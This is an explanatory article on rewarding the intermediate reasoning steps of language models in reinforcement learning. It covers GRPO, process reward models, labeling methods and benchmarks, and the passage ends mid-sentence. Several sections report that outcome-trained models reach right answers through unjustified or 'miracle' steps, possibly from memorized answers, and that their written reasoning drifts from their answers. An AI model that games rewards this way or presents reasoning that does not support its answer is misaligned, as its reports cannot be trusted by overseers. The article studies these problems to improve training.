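# Rewarding the reasoning steps of language models without rewarding steps that only sound right

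## Why reward the steps of a solution and not only its answer?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try a task, scoring the result, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Developers use it to make language models better at mathematics, programming and other tasks that require several steps of reasoning. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) calls training on automatically checkable results the dominant recipe for this. Because the models write out their reasoning before they answer, a developer can score the answer, the steps, or both. An outcome reward depends only on the end result, such as whether the answer matches a reference or the code passes its tests. A process reward depends on the quality of the intermediate steps. It gives more detailed feedback, but a model can sometimes earn it by writing fluent text that justifies nothing.

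A small example shows the difference. Two numbers add up to 10; what is the largest value their product can have? Suppose a model writes:

1. Call the numbers x and 10 − x. Their product is x(10 − x).
2. Swapping the two numbers leaves the product unchanged, so by symmetry it is largest when they are equal.
3. Equal numbers that add up to 10 are 5 and 5, so the answer is 5 × 5 = 25.

The answer is right, but step 2 is unjustified, meaning that it does not follow from what precedes it, even though its content is true. The sum of the squares, x² + (10 − x)², has the same symmetry, but it is smallest when the numbers are equal (50, against 100 for 10 and 0). A sound solution needs more than symmetry, for instance the fact that x(10 − x) = 25 − (x − 5)², which cannot exceed 25 because a square is never negative.

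The outcome check, meaning whatever decides whether the end result counts as right, compares 25 with 25 and gives an outcome reward of 1, as it would for the sound solution. A process reward that works as intended would reward step 1 but not step 2. Step 3 is harder to score because its arithmetic is fine but its conclusion rests on step 2. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels the solution up to a given point instead of labeling isolated steps, on the grounds that everything after an error inherits it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the OpenAI study that made step-by-step feedback prominent, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label solutions only as far as the first mistake.

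### How a reward changes the model

The policy is the language model being trained. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. An attempt, also called a rollout or trajectory, is one complete solution drawn from the policy. Training raises the probability of the tokens in some attempts and lowers it in others, so the algorithm needs a standard for what counts as a good result on a given problem. Getting 25 on an easy question deserves little credit if the policy nearly always gets it.

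An older method, PPO, estimates that standard with a second neural network, typically about as large as the policy. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed the second network. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, draws a group of G attempts at the same problem and compares them with one another. The advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation,

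where r_i is the attempt's reward. A positive advantage makes the attempt's tokens more likely and a negative one makes them less likely.

In a group of four attempts at the problem above, the first is the symmetry solution and gets reward 1. The second derives 25 − (x − 5)² correctly but reports 5, the value of x, instead of the product, so it gets 0. The other two go wrong from the start and also get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, so the first attempt's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each of the others has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. These values match the general formula in *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026), which gives right attempts √((1 − p̂)/p̂) and wrong ones −√(p̂/(1 − p̂)) when a fraction p̂ of the group is right. Right attempts therefore get a larger advantage when they are rarer. If three of the four had been right, each of those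 three would have received only +0.58.

### The same credit for every token

GRPO with an outcome reward applies the same number to every token in an attempt. In the example, the words "by symmetry" get +1.73 along with everything around them, and the second attempt's correct algebra gets −0.58 because of a slip in its last line. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained that a successful attempt may contain several wrong turns and that training reinforces all of them. He called it "sucking supervision through a straw", though he thought earlier methods were much worse.

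Some of this evens out over many attempts. A mistake that usually leads to a wrong answer will appear more often in attempts with a negative advantage, so on balance training will discourage it. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treats the shared advantage as a source of variance, or noise in the updates. Bad steps that still lead to right answers are a bigger problem, because an outcome reward doesn't discourage them. The "by symmetry" in step 2 gives the right answer to many textbook questions of this kind, so attempts that use it will tend to beat their group's average, and more sampling only makes the push toward it steadier.

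Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, measured this kind of drift in chess, where an engine can check much of what a model writes. They first taught two 8-billion-parameter models to discuss candidate moves in a fixed format and to estimate each move's chance of winning. They then ran GRPO, rewarding only the chosen move. Both models went from picking the best move about 21% of the time to about 54%, but they became less likely to choose the move that their own text rated highest. One model chose that move in 98% of positions before GRPO and 31% after, while the other fell from 96% to 72%. Part of the drop may come from the models abandoning a format they had only just learned, so its size is probably not a good guide to other settings.

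The same team's results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, were more mixed. Outcome training raised a small model's accuracy from 45% to 76%, but the share of answers that matched the conclusion of the written reasoning fell from 82% to 62%. The share of correct calculations within the steps went from 64% to 66%, although the paper's abstract suggests that the arithmetic got worse. When the team also rewarded intermediate claims that a program could verify, accuracy stayed at 76%, while correct calculations rose to 91% and matching conclusions to 89%.

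A process reward can locate an error within a solution. Lightman and colleagues make this point about reward models, which learn to score solutions from labeled examples. On hard problems most solutions contain an error, so labeling a whole solution "wrong" gives little information, while labeling each step shows where the error is. Shao and colleagues also describe a version of GRPO that uses step scores. It normalizes the scores across all steps in the group, then gives each token the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward. If the three steps of the symmetry solution had normalized scores of +0.5, −2.0 and +0.5, their tokens would get advantages of −1.0, −1.5 and +0.5. The unjustified second step rightly gets the largest penalty. The harmless first step is also penalized because its sum includes the second step's score, so even step rewards can penalize steps that contain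 no error.

### Groups that carry no signal

Outcome rewards have a second weakness, which comes from the comparison within the group. If all G attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, and implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by it.) The same happens if all of them succeed. For a problem that the policy solves with probability p, and rewards of 0 or 1, the chance of such a group is

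p^G + (1 − p)^G.

With p = 0.05 and G = 8, this is 0.05⁸ + 0.95⁸, or about 0.663, so about two groups in three produce no update. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that, on hard problems, the chance of a useful group is roughly G × p. At p = 0.01, that is 8%. The share of wasted samples is therefore highest on the problems from which the model has most to learn. Larger groups reduce this share. With 64 attempts per problem, as Shao and colleagues used, it falls below 4% at p = 0.05, but the model has to generate eight times as much text.

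In practice, the waste can be greater than you would expect from a model's average success rate, because problems vary widely in difficulty. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four attempts while training a 9-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Every attempt failed in 55% of the groups and every attempt succeeded in another 14%, so the model could learn from only 31%. After 200 training steps, accuracy had risen only from 25.5% to 28.4%. With groups of eight, it reached 81.7%.

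Such groups provide no training signal because the group mean is subtracted from each reward, so they may still be useful under a different scheme. Nie and colleagues also tried a fixed standard in place of the mean, giving +1 to every right attempt and −1 to every wrong one, and reached 73.8% with groups of four. But a fixed standard penalizes all the failures in a group equally, whether an attempt went wrong only in its last line or was nonsense throughout.

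Step scores can. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) points out that an outcome reward shared by the whole group cancels when one subtracts the mean, leaving only the differences in process reward. In the simplest version, an attempt's total reward is wE + (1 − w)P_i, where E is the common outcome reward, P_i the attempt's process reward and w a weight below 1. Subtracting the mean removes wE. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes the factor (1 − w) as well, and the advantage becomes

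A_i = (P_i − mean of P) / standard deviation of P.

Under standard GRPO, giving an unreliable step scorer a small weight does not make it harmless in groups where all the outcomes agree, because the step scores alone determine the advantages there. Suppose four failed attempts have process rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3. Their advantages are +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82, whether the step scores make up half of the total reward or a hundredth of it. This is one reason for gates, which are rules that restrict when step scores count, for example only after a right answer.

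### What "a good step" can mean

So far a good step has meant one that follows from what came before. Researchers also use the phrase for a step that raises the chance of a right answer, and a scorer may in effect be measuring something else again, namely whether the step reads well. Four possible steps in the example problem show how these properties come apart:

| Step | Follows? | Raises the chance of a right answer? | Reads well? |
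|---|---|---|---|
| "By symmetry, the product is largest when the numbers are equal." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Since x + (10 − x) = 10, the two numbers do indeed add up to 10." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "= 25 − (x−5)² ≤ 25, eq. at 5" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "A product grows with its factors, so we should make one number as large as possible." | No | No | Yes |

The literature on process reward models (PRMs), trained models that score each step of an attempt, uses two definitions of a step's quality. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* counts a step as an error if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the context. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead defines quality as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the solution so far. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) acknowledges in a footnote that the name PRM is used for both kinds of model.

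The choice matters for step 2. If the policy solves the problem 25% of the time from the beginning and 95% of the time once it has written "by symmetry", a scorer that estimates the probability of reaching the correct answer should rate that step very highly, and the rating would be correct by the scorer's own definition. Such a scorer gives earlier and denser feedback than an outcome reward, but neither checks whether a step is justified.

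Rewarding steps only for following from earlier ones also has a drawback, because a model can write true but pointless sentences indefinitely. Lightman and colleagues told their labelers to mark a step "positive" only if it was correct and made progress, and "neutral" if it was correct but made none. In the first phase of the project, when solutions were built one step at a time, some got stuck in long runs of neutral steps.

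Researchers also disagree about how much reasoning a step can skip and still follow from the earlier steps. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, describe a solution that states the root of a quadratic equation before doing the simplifications that lead to it. They train their scorer to reject such a step, whether or not it is true, because it comes too early. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, would call the step valid, because a reader could eventually deduce it, but incoherent, because the text has not yet supplied what the deduction needs. They concede that coherence is partly subjective. One group of annotators marked "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step, and another marked it as unnecessary.

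Rewarding steps can unintentionally reward good prose in place of good reasoning, because the judges of steps are often language models, and fluency sways them. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted four true statements into the reasoning behind answers to factual questions, breaking its flow. Nearly all the judge models then accepted fewer of the answers. *C2-Faith* (2026) altered steps so that they no longer followed logically, then examined the explanations of one judge, OpenAI's o4-mini. When the judge missed an alteration, it tended to affirm that the step "directly follows". The altered steps it missed were disproportionately rich in procedural words such as "let" and "substitute", while those it caught more often contained concrete mathematical objects. This pattern suggests that a bad step justified only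 "by symmetry" would be hard to catch.

### Formal and informal reasoning

A program can settle whether a step follows if the argument is written in a formal language with fixed rules of inference, such as that of the proof checker Lean. The program tests every inference against the rules. In Lean, step 2 would need a proof that x(10 − x) ≤ 25 for all x, and the remark about symmetry would not be enough. Since the checker accepts a proof only if every part passes, an outcome reward for formal proofs already covers the validity of the steps. Uniform credit and silent groups remain problems, because a failed proof may still receive zero however many of its steps are valid.

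Most of what language models write on the way to an answer is informal reasoning, meaning reasoning in ordinary language, which no program can check mechanically. *ReCEval* (2023) calls such chains of reasoning "informal proofs". Parts of them may still be checkable, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends mechanical tests wherever possible, such as recomputing the arithmetic, over judgments of plausibility. Kim and colleagues trained the models to put each checkable claim in a predictable place, because free text would have required a language model as judge, which they considered expensive and noisy.

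A calculator can confirm that 5 × 5 = 25, but checking a step justified "by symmetry" takes a person or a grader, meaning a language model that judges reasoning or proofs in ordinary language. If the task had been to *prove* that 25 is the maximum, there would have been no final number to match, and the outcome check would also have needed a person or a grader.

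## Where do scores for single steps come from, and how accurate are they?

A process reward model learns to score steps from labeled examples, so the source of the labels affects both what its scores measure and how well it finds mistakes.

### Labels from people

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, is an early comparison of step labels and outcome labels on GSM8K. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that stated something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Earlier steps counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. The team removed about a fifth of the data because of unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems, which left 9,856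 step labels on 1,560 solutions. If the definition is read literally, the "by symmetry" step from the earlier example would count as correct, because its claim is true and the model wouldn't need to undo it.

The team trained a PRM on these labels and, for comparison, an outcome reward model (ORM), which learns only from whether the final answer was right. They used each scorer to pick one of 96 attempts per problem. The final answer was wrong on 14.1% of problems with the PRM and 14.8% with the ORM. Among the picked attempts with right answers, 3.5% contained a wrong step with the PRM and 4.4% with the ORM, a difference well within the disagreement between raters. The PRM also started from the ORM's weights, to make up for the small number of human labels, so the comparison does not fully separate the two kinds of training.

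More surprisingly, the ORM's step-by-step predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that the result may be specific to tasks like theirs, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer and the two kinds of label are nearly the same.

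PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues built at OpenAI, is far larger. It has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote the solutions. Labelers knew the final answer but saw no reference solution, because the team did not want to bias them toward one method. To take part in the main phase, they had to match the researchers' judgments on at least 75% of 30 test questions. A step had to be reasonable as well as correct, so whether "by symmetry" passed would have depended on the labeler's judgment.

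In each of ten rounds, the team ranked new solutions with their current PRM and had people label the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers. Such a solution must contain at least one step that the PRM had wrongly accepted. In a simulation with smaller models, this kind of selection made labels about 2.6 times as useful as random selection did.

The finished PRM solved 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems by picking the best of many sampled solutions. It beat an ORM, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. But the ORM had learned from a different and much larger set of solutions, so the team ran a more controlled comparison on smaller models, with the large PRM standing in for human labelers. They trained scorers on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

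- a label for each step, from the large PRM;
- one label for the whole solution, also from the large PRM;
- one label for the whole solution, from checking the final answer.

Step labels worked best and final-answer labels worst. Both kinds of whole-solution label count as outcome supervision because they don't locate the error, but the large PRM can reject a solution that reaches the correct answer, 25, by bad reasoning, while the answer check cannot. Part of the advantage of step labels over final-answer labels therefore comes from catching false positives (flawed solutions that a check accepts), and the rest comes from locating errors. Lightman and colleagues prefer the large PRM's whole-solution labels as the baseline because they think MATH exaggerates the problem of false positives, but they leave the choice to readers. The final-answer baseline seems more realistic for a developer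 who has only an answer key.

Their results may also explain why the DeepMind study found so little difference. A few step labels work about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels work better only when there are many of them.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with a calculation. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they took a solution up to a given step, had a language model (the completer) finish it N times, and compared the final answers with the known one. The soft label is the share of continuations that end right:

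soft label = (number of right answers) / N.

The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation ends right and 0 otherwise.

A wrong step can score well under both rules. Suppose a model is asked for the largest product of two numbers that add up to 10. It correctly writes the product as x(10 − x), but then continues, "Expanding, the product is x² − 10x." The sign is wrong, since the product is 10x − x². The completer then writes eight continuations from this step. In six, it finds that the expression has its turning point at x = 5, returns to the original numbers, and multiplies 5 × 5 to get 25. In the other two, it substitutes 5 into the faulty expression and reports −25. The wrong step therefore gets a soft label of 6/8 = 0.75 and a hard label of 1.

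The turning point is the same with either sign, so the mistake doesn't affect a continuation that goes back to the original numbers. The sound first step might get only 2/8 = 0.25 if the completer seldom finds a way to continue from there. A PRM trained on these soft labels would learn to score the false step higher, even if both labels accurately estimate the chance of a right answer.

Sampling more continuations makes the hard label worse. If the completer recovers from an error with probability q, at least one of N continuations will end right with probability

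1 − (1 − q)^N.

With q = 0.25, the false step passes 68% of the time with four continuations and 90% of the time with eight. *Math-Shepherd* reports a similar pattern in a comparison with human labels for 160 steps from GSM8K. Hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more, a drop that Wang and colleagues attribute to false positives. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels with more continuations, but scorers trained on soft and hard labels performed about equally well.

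On difficult problems, the opposite error becomes common. If a step is sound but the completer can finish the problem from there only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail about 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and the step gets a hard label of 0. The label thus depends on the completer's ability as well as the step's quality.

Sampling from every step also takes a lot of computation. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation with OmegaPRM, which looks for the first error by binary search. It samples continuations from the midpoint of a wrong solution. If any reaches the right answer, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half; otherwise, it searches the first half. For a 16-step solution with eight continuations at a time, this takes about four rounds and 32 continuations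 instead of 128. OmegaPRM also stores the continuations in a tree and reuses them. With the same amount of computation, it produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from sampling at every step. The team trained on 1.5 million of the OmegaPRM labels.

The search works reliably only if the completer never recovers from a mistake. Suppose the sign error is in step 3 of 16, but one of the eight continuations from step 8 happens to reach the right answer. The search then moves to the second half and never returns to step 3. Luo and colleagues acknowledge errors of both kinds in their labels. To reduce these errors, they filtered out problems that were very easy or very hard for the model. On a small test set, their best scorer classified 70.1% of steps correctly.

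They also cut solutions into pieces of roughly equal length, even if that split a sentence or an argument, and the resulting scorer still did well at picking right answers. This makes sense for a score that estimates the chance of success, because a solution has some chance of success after any fragment, even though half a sentence can't be judged on whether it follows from the earlier steps.

### Judgments from other language models

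A developer can instead ask a language model whether each step is correct. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team did this in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, a study of labeling methods. They had a 72-billion-parameter model judge every step in 860,000 solutions and trained a PRM on its judgments. Like human labels, these labels are meant to show whether a step is correct, but they miss errors the model can't recognize.

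The team also combined the judge with sampled continuations, keeping a solution only if both methods placed the first error at the same step. This left about 40% of the data. The PRM trained on this smaller set found errors much better than one trained on the continuation labels alone, and about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Hard and soft continuation labels gave similar results before filtering, probably because noise hid the difference, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. Once the judge has removed many of the recovered errors, a score of 0.5 for a sound step mostly reflects how hard the rest of the problem is.

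A typical PRM scores a step as soon as it has read it, without working anything out first. A critic model writes an analysis before giving its verdict. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested general language models as critics, prompting them to go through a solution paragraph by paragraph and identify the earliest error. One solution wrongly assumed that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The critic, QwQ-32B-Preview, tested the equation with an angle of 30°, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and identified the right paragraph.

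Such a critique can detect an unjustified step, because the model can try to supply the missing justification and fail. But it takes a page of text to reach a verdict that a PRM gives in one number. The *C2-Faith* experiments also showed that a model can write an explanation without really checking the step. Developers can train models specifically to write critiques, but Zheng and colleagues considered that a substantial separate project and tested only prompting.

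### Scores learned from final answers alone

Another approach trains a scorer on whole solutions marked right or wrong, without labels for individual steps. The scorer must learn from these solutions which steps deserve credit, and what it learns depends on how the training method relates each solution's label to its steps.

The simplest way is to copy the label onto every step. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, show what this produces. Suppose the scorer gives a value f to a partial solution, and training minimizes the squared difference between f and the final label y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the same partial solution occurs in many attempts, the best value for f is the average of their labels, so

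f(partial solution) = probability that the final answer will be right.

Sampled continuations estimate this same quantity, but this method doesn't need the extra sampling. Yu and colleagues see that as an advantage because they want to guide a model toward right answers while it is still writing. The proof applies to a perfectly fitted scorer, so it is compatible with the finding that a real ORM on GSM8K agreed better with human step labels. On harder material, where more wrong steps lead to right answers, the ORM's scores would probably diverge from the human labels.

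PRIME, a 2025 training method whose name stands for process reinforcement through implicit rewards, obtains step scores from a pair of language models. One is a fixed reference and the other learns from outcomes. The score of a step is

β × log(probability of the step under the trained scorer / its probability under the reference),

where β is a constant. If the trained scorer makes a step twice as likely as the reference does, the step earns β × log 2, or about 0.69β. Adding up the steps gives a score for the whole solution, and training raises that total for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others. Because only outcome labels are necessary, the developer can keep updating the scorer while the policy changes.

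*The Weakest Link Tells It All* objects that adding up step scores spreads credit evenly over all the steps, regardless of which ones were responsible for the result. In effect, a step scores well if it is typical of successful attempts. A step like "by symmetry" would probably score well, so implicit rewards are closer to measuring the chance of a right answer than whether the step is justified.

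The same paper proposes to treat a solution as only as good as its worst part. Its scorer estimates, after each step t, the probability p_t that the solution so far contains an error. In principle the whole solution should get the largest of these values. But the last estimate covers the entire solution, so a scorer can predict the label from that one alone. When the researchers trained with the maximum, it soon gave meaningful predictions only at the end, like an ORM. They replaced the maximum with a weighted average:

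P(error) = Σ w_t p_t, with w_t = e^(p_t/α) / Σ_j e^(p_j/α).

The constant α controls how strongly the weights favor suspicious points. For estimates of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the maximum is 0.9 and the plain average is 0.6. The formula gives 0.87 with α = 0.1 and 0.71 with α = 1. Every point keeps some weight, so the scorer also has to learn something about the early steps.

This method aims to measure correctness, but its labels still come from final answers. A solution that gets 25 "by symmetry" is labeled error-free in the training data, and the paper acknowledges that such cases break its central assumption. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the human step labels in PRM800K with one label per solution, which was "wrong" if any step was wrong. A scorer trained on these labels did nearly as well as one trained on all the step labels. As in the OpenAI experiments, a strict judgment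 of the whole solution seems to provide much of the benefit of step labels.

### Rules that check steps

For some tasks, a program can check steps without a learned scorer. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) applies this to medical research, where reviewers assess whether a study's design could have biased its results. Published guidelines define the criteria and how individual judgments lead to an overall rating, so fixed rules can check a model's intermediate decisions. The paper reports an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, up to 6.5% higher than with outcome rewards alone. The overall rating also agreed much better with the decisions meant to support it.

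The chess and arithmetic checks that Kim and colleagues used work in a similar way. A parser extracts each claim k from the model's text, a rule or a chess engine gives it a score r_k between 0 and 1, and the reward is the weighted sum

R = Σ w_k r_k,

with weights that add up to 1. Claims that don't apply to a given problem drop out.

Rules of this kind usually show only that a claim is true, not that it follows from the earlier steps. The medical example goes further because its guidelines also specify how the conclusion depends on the earlier decisions, but few tasks have such guidelines.

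### Finding the first wrong step

The usual test of step scorers is ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues built from 3,400 solutions by twelve open models. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two sets of mostly olympiad-level questions, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A scorer must identify the earliest wrong step or mark the solution as error-free. With a PRM, the step chosen is usually the first whose score falls below a threshold. Missing justifications and invalid deductions count as errors, so the benchmark comes close to testing whether each step follows from what came before.

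The F1 score on ProcessBench is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on flawed solutions and one on sound ones:

F1 = 2 × (flawed accuracy) × (sound accuracy) / (their sum).

A scorer that accepts every solution gets 0% on the flawed ones, so its F1 is 0. A scorer that locates the error in 29.8% of flawed solutions and accepts 86.3% of sound ones has an F1 of 44.3.

The scorers below all started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. The first four rows come from Zhang and colleagues, and the last two come from *The Weakest Link Tells It All*.

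| Source of the scores | What a high score should mean | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd's data | Likely to end right | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Continuations, Qwen's 860,000 solutions | Likely to end right | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge model, the same 860,000 solutions | Correct | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | Correct and reasonable | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
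| Outcomes only, implicit rewards | Typical of right attempts | 45.2 | 25.1 | 32.5 |
| Outcomes only, weakest link | No error so far | 65.7 | 19.9 | 40.2 |

The two rows that share 860,000 solutions give the cleanest comparison. The scorer trained on continuation labels does better on grade-school problems but much worse on olympiad ones, as one would expect if the labels are wrong when a continuation recovers from an error or fails to finish from a sound step. On Omni-MATH, the continuation-trained scorer found the first error in only 12.1% of flawed solutions and rejected nearly half of the sound ones. The weakest-link scorer learned from Math-Shepherd's solutions without the step labels, yet did much better than the scorer trained with them. The scorer trained on human labels did best, even though it used the fewest solutions, about 264,000, and all of them came from MATH.

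The order changes when the task is to pick the best of eight solutions, judged by the final answer. Zhang and colleagues found continuation labels slightly ahead at 65.9%, followed by the judge's labels at 65.3% and human labels at 64.9%. A simple majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2%. The differences are small, but they help explain why the Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM papers both reported beating PRM800K. Those papers mainly tested the selection of right answers, a task to which an estimate of the chance of success is well suited. The Qwen team also found that existing PRMs often give their lowest score to the step with the final answer, which suggests that they partly judge the answer rather than the reasoning.

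Critics already outscored PRMs in 2024. The human-labeled PRM in the table was the best of the six PRMs in the original ProcessBench study, at 56.5. Prompted as critics, GPT-4o scored 61.9, QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5 and OpenAI's o1-mini 87.9. On Omni-MATH, o1-mini still scored 82.4. These models are now far out of date, so the strongest current critics can presumably score higher.

Trained scorers seem to have improved more slowly. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that the PRM the Qwen team released in January 2025 still had the best overall result on ProcessBench among the scorers it compared. The paper attributes this to the PRM's additional large-scale step supervision, and reports that a scorer trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels did very badly. Progress on problems with images looks similarly modest. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability-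 and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports an overall F1 of 62.2 on VisualProcessBench, against 59.8 for a standard PRM. This benchmark counts individual steps, so its scores are not comparable with those on ProcessBench.

High scores on ProcessBench may also overstate a scorer's accuracy. Its annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and could see reference solutions, yet the first three agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. The team added up to two more annotators when necessary, and discarded about 30% of all solutions because no three people agreed. The benchmark therefore keeps only solutions on which experts could agree, and may leave out those with steps that are hard to judge, such as "by symmetry". The solutions are also short, averaging between five and nine steps.

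A training reward that scores every step also needs more than the location of the first error. According to *GPRM* (2026), PRMBench tests whether a scorer can find all the wrong steps in a solution, including the first. On that benchmark, Agrawal and colleagues reduced the share of wrong steps that their scorer accepted, though the share of correct steps that it rejected rose by a smaller amount. They consider this a good trade because they think rejecting a correct step does not directly harm the policy. That may understate the harm, because under GRPO with step rewards, a low score for a correct step makes that step less likely and can also make the steps before it less likely.

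## How often does a correct answer rest on an invalid step?

An outcome reward treats all right answers alike, so it matters how many of them come from bad reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined this in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model they had trained only on whether its final answers were right. They sampled four attempts at each of 170 problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and two American school competitions, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways flawed reasoning had led to right answers. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then judged the attempts, sorted the flawed ones and revised the list.

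| Kind of flaw | Typical case | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't 0, when the solution happens to be x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | "Canceling" the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then concluding that n² + n is always even | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct x = 1003 after some confused work, with no justification | 21 |
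| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when the largest area does occur there | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

The "by symmetry" solution from the earlier example would count as an unverified assumption. One typical symptom listed in the team's instructions to Gemini is assuming that an extreme value occurs "when variables are equal".

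The flaws vary in severity. One extra line can often repair a neglected precondition, but a miracle step leaves no argument to repair. A single attempt can also contain several flaws. In one attempt, the model had to find two unknown functions, f and g. After two failed approaches, it wrote down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it, which is a miracle step. It tested the pair only at n = 1 and declared it the solution for every n. It then computed f²(n), meaning f applied twice, as n² instead of n, though this didn't affect the answer.

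Another attempt reached the right answer by coincidence. In the problem, a point is reflected in the x-axis, moved up by 2 and reflected in the y-axis. After six rounds of these three moves it is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model worked backwards but counted each undone move as a whole round, so it stopped after six moves, which is only two rounds, and answered (−7, −1). This method gave the right answer only because one round takes (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y), so two rounds return any point to its starting position. With four rounds instead of six, the same method would have given (−7, 3), while the right answer would still have been (−7, −1).

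Annotators also labeled a set of right answers so that the team could check an automatic judge against their labels. They found flawed reasoning behind 152 of 403 right answers from the outcome-trained model, or 38%. When these answers were pooled with those of a second model, which the team trained differently, the share ranged from 14% on MATH to 41% on AIME, 45% on AMC and 53% on OlympiadBench. An outcome gate would pass all of these flawed attempts because it checks only the final answer.

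The figure is even higher when any wrong step counts. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge every step in about 1,000 attempts by Qwen3-8B. Of the 388 attempts with right answers, exactly half contained at least one step that the judge considered wrong. Such steps made up 18.2% of all steps in those attempts. In the attempts with wrong answers, the judge considered 49.9% of the steps correct. The estimate depends on one model's verdicts and counts a harmless slip in arithmetic the same as a missing derivation, so it isn't directly comparable with the 38%.

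### Do miracle steps come from memory?

Mang and colleagues suspect that correct answers often rest on invalid steps. All four benchmarks were public before Qwen3 appeared, so the model may have seen the questions and answers in training. It could then give a memorized answer when its derivation stalls.

To test this, the team made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its top 64 guesses using beam search, which keeps the most probable outputs as the text grows. Depending on the benchmark, the right answer was among the guesses for 33% to 73% of samples. It was there for 83% of problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems whose solutions had other kinds of flaws.

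The gap fits the memory explanation, but it could also arise because some answers are easier to guess. If the answer is a small whole number, a model that has never seen the problem can cover many of the possibilities in 64 guesses. A model might also work out part of the solution internally without writing it down. The team acknowledges that the probe shows only a correlation. Stronger evidence would require knowing what was in the training data, or repeating the probe on problems written after the model's training. The comparison may also rest on only the 21 attempts with miracle steps in the table above, in which case a gap of 20 percentage points amounts to about four attempts.

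### Stronger models and harder problems

Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 problems that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Each leading model tried each problem once, and annotators judged the reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25.

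These shares range from 14% to 48%, but they are not general error rates, because the team chose problems where bad reasoning can easily lead to the right answer. The figure for o4-mini may be too high even for these problems, because its arguments were so terse that annotators had trouble judging them.

One of the problems asks how many pairs of positive numbers (a, b) satisfy

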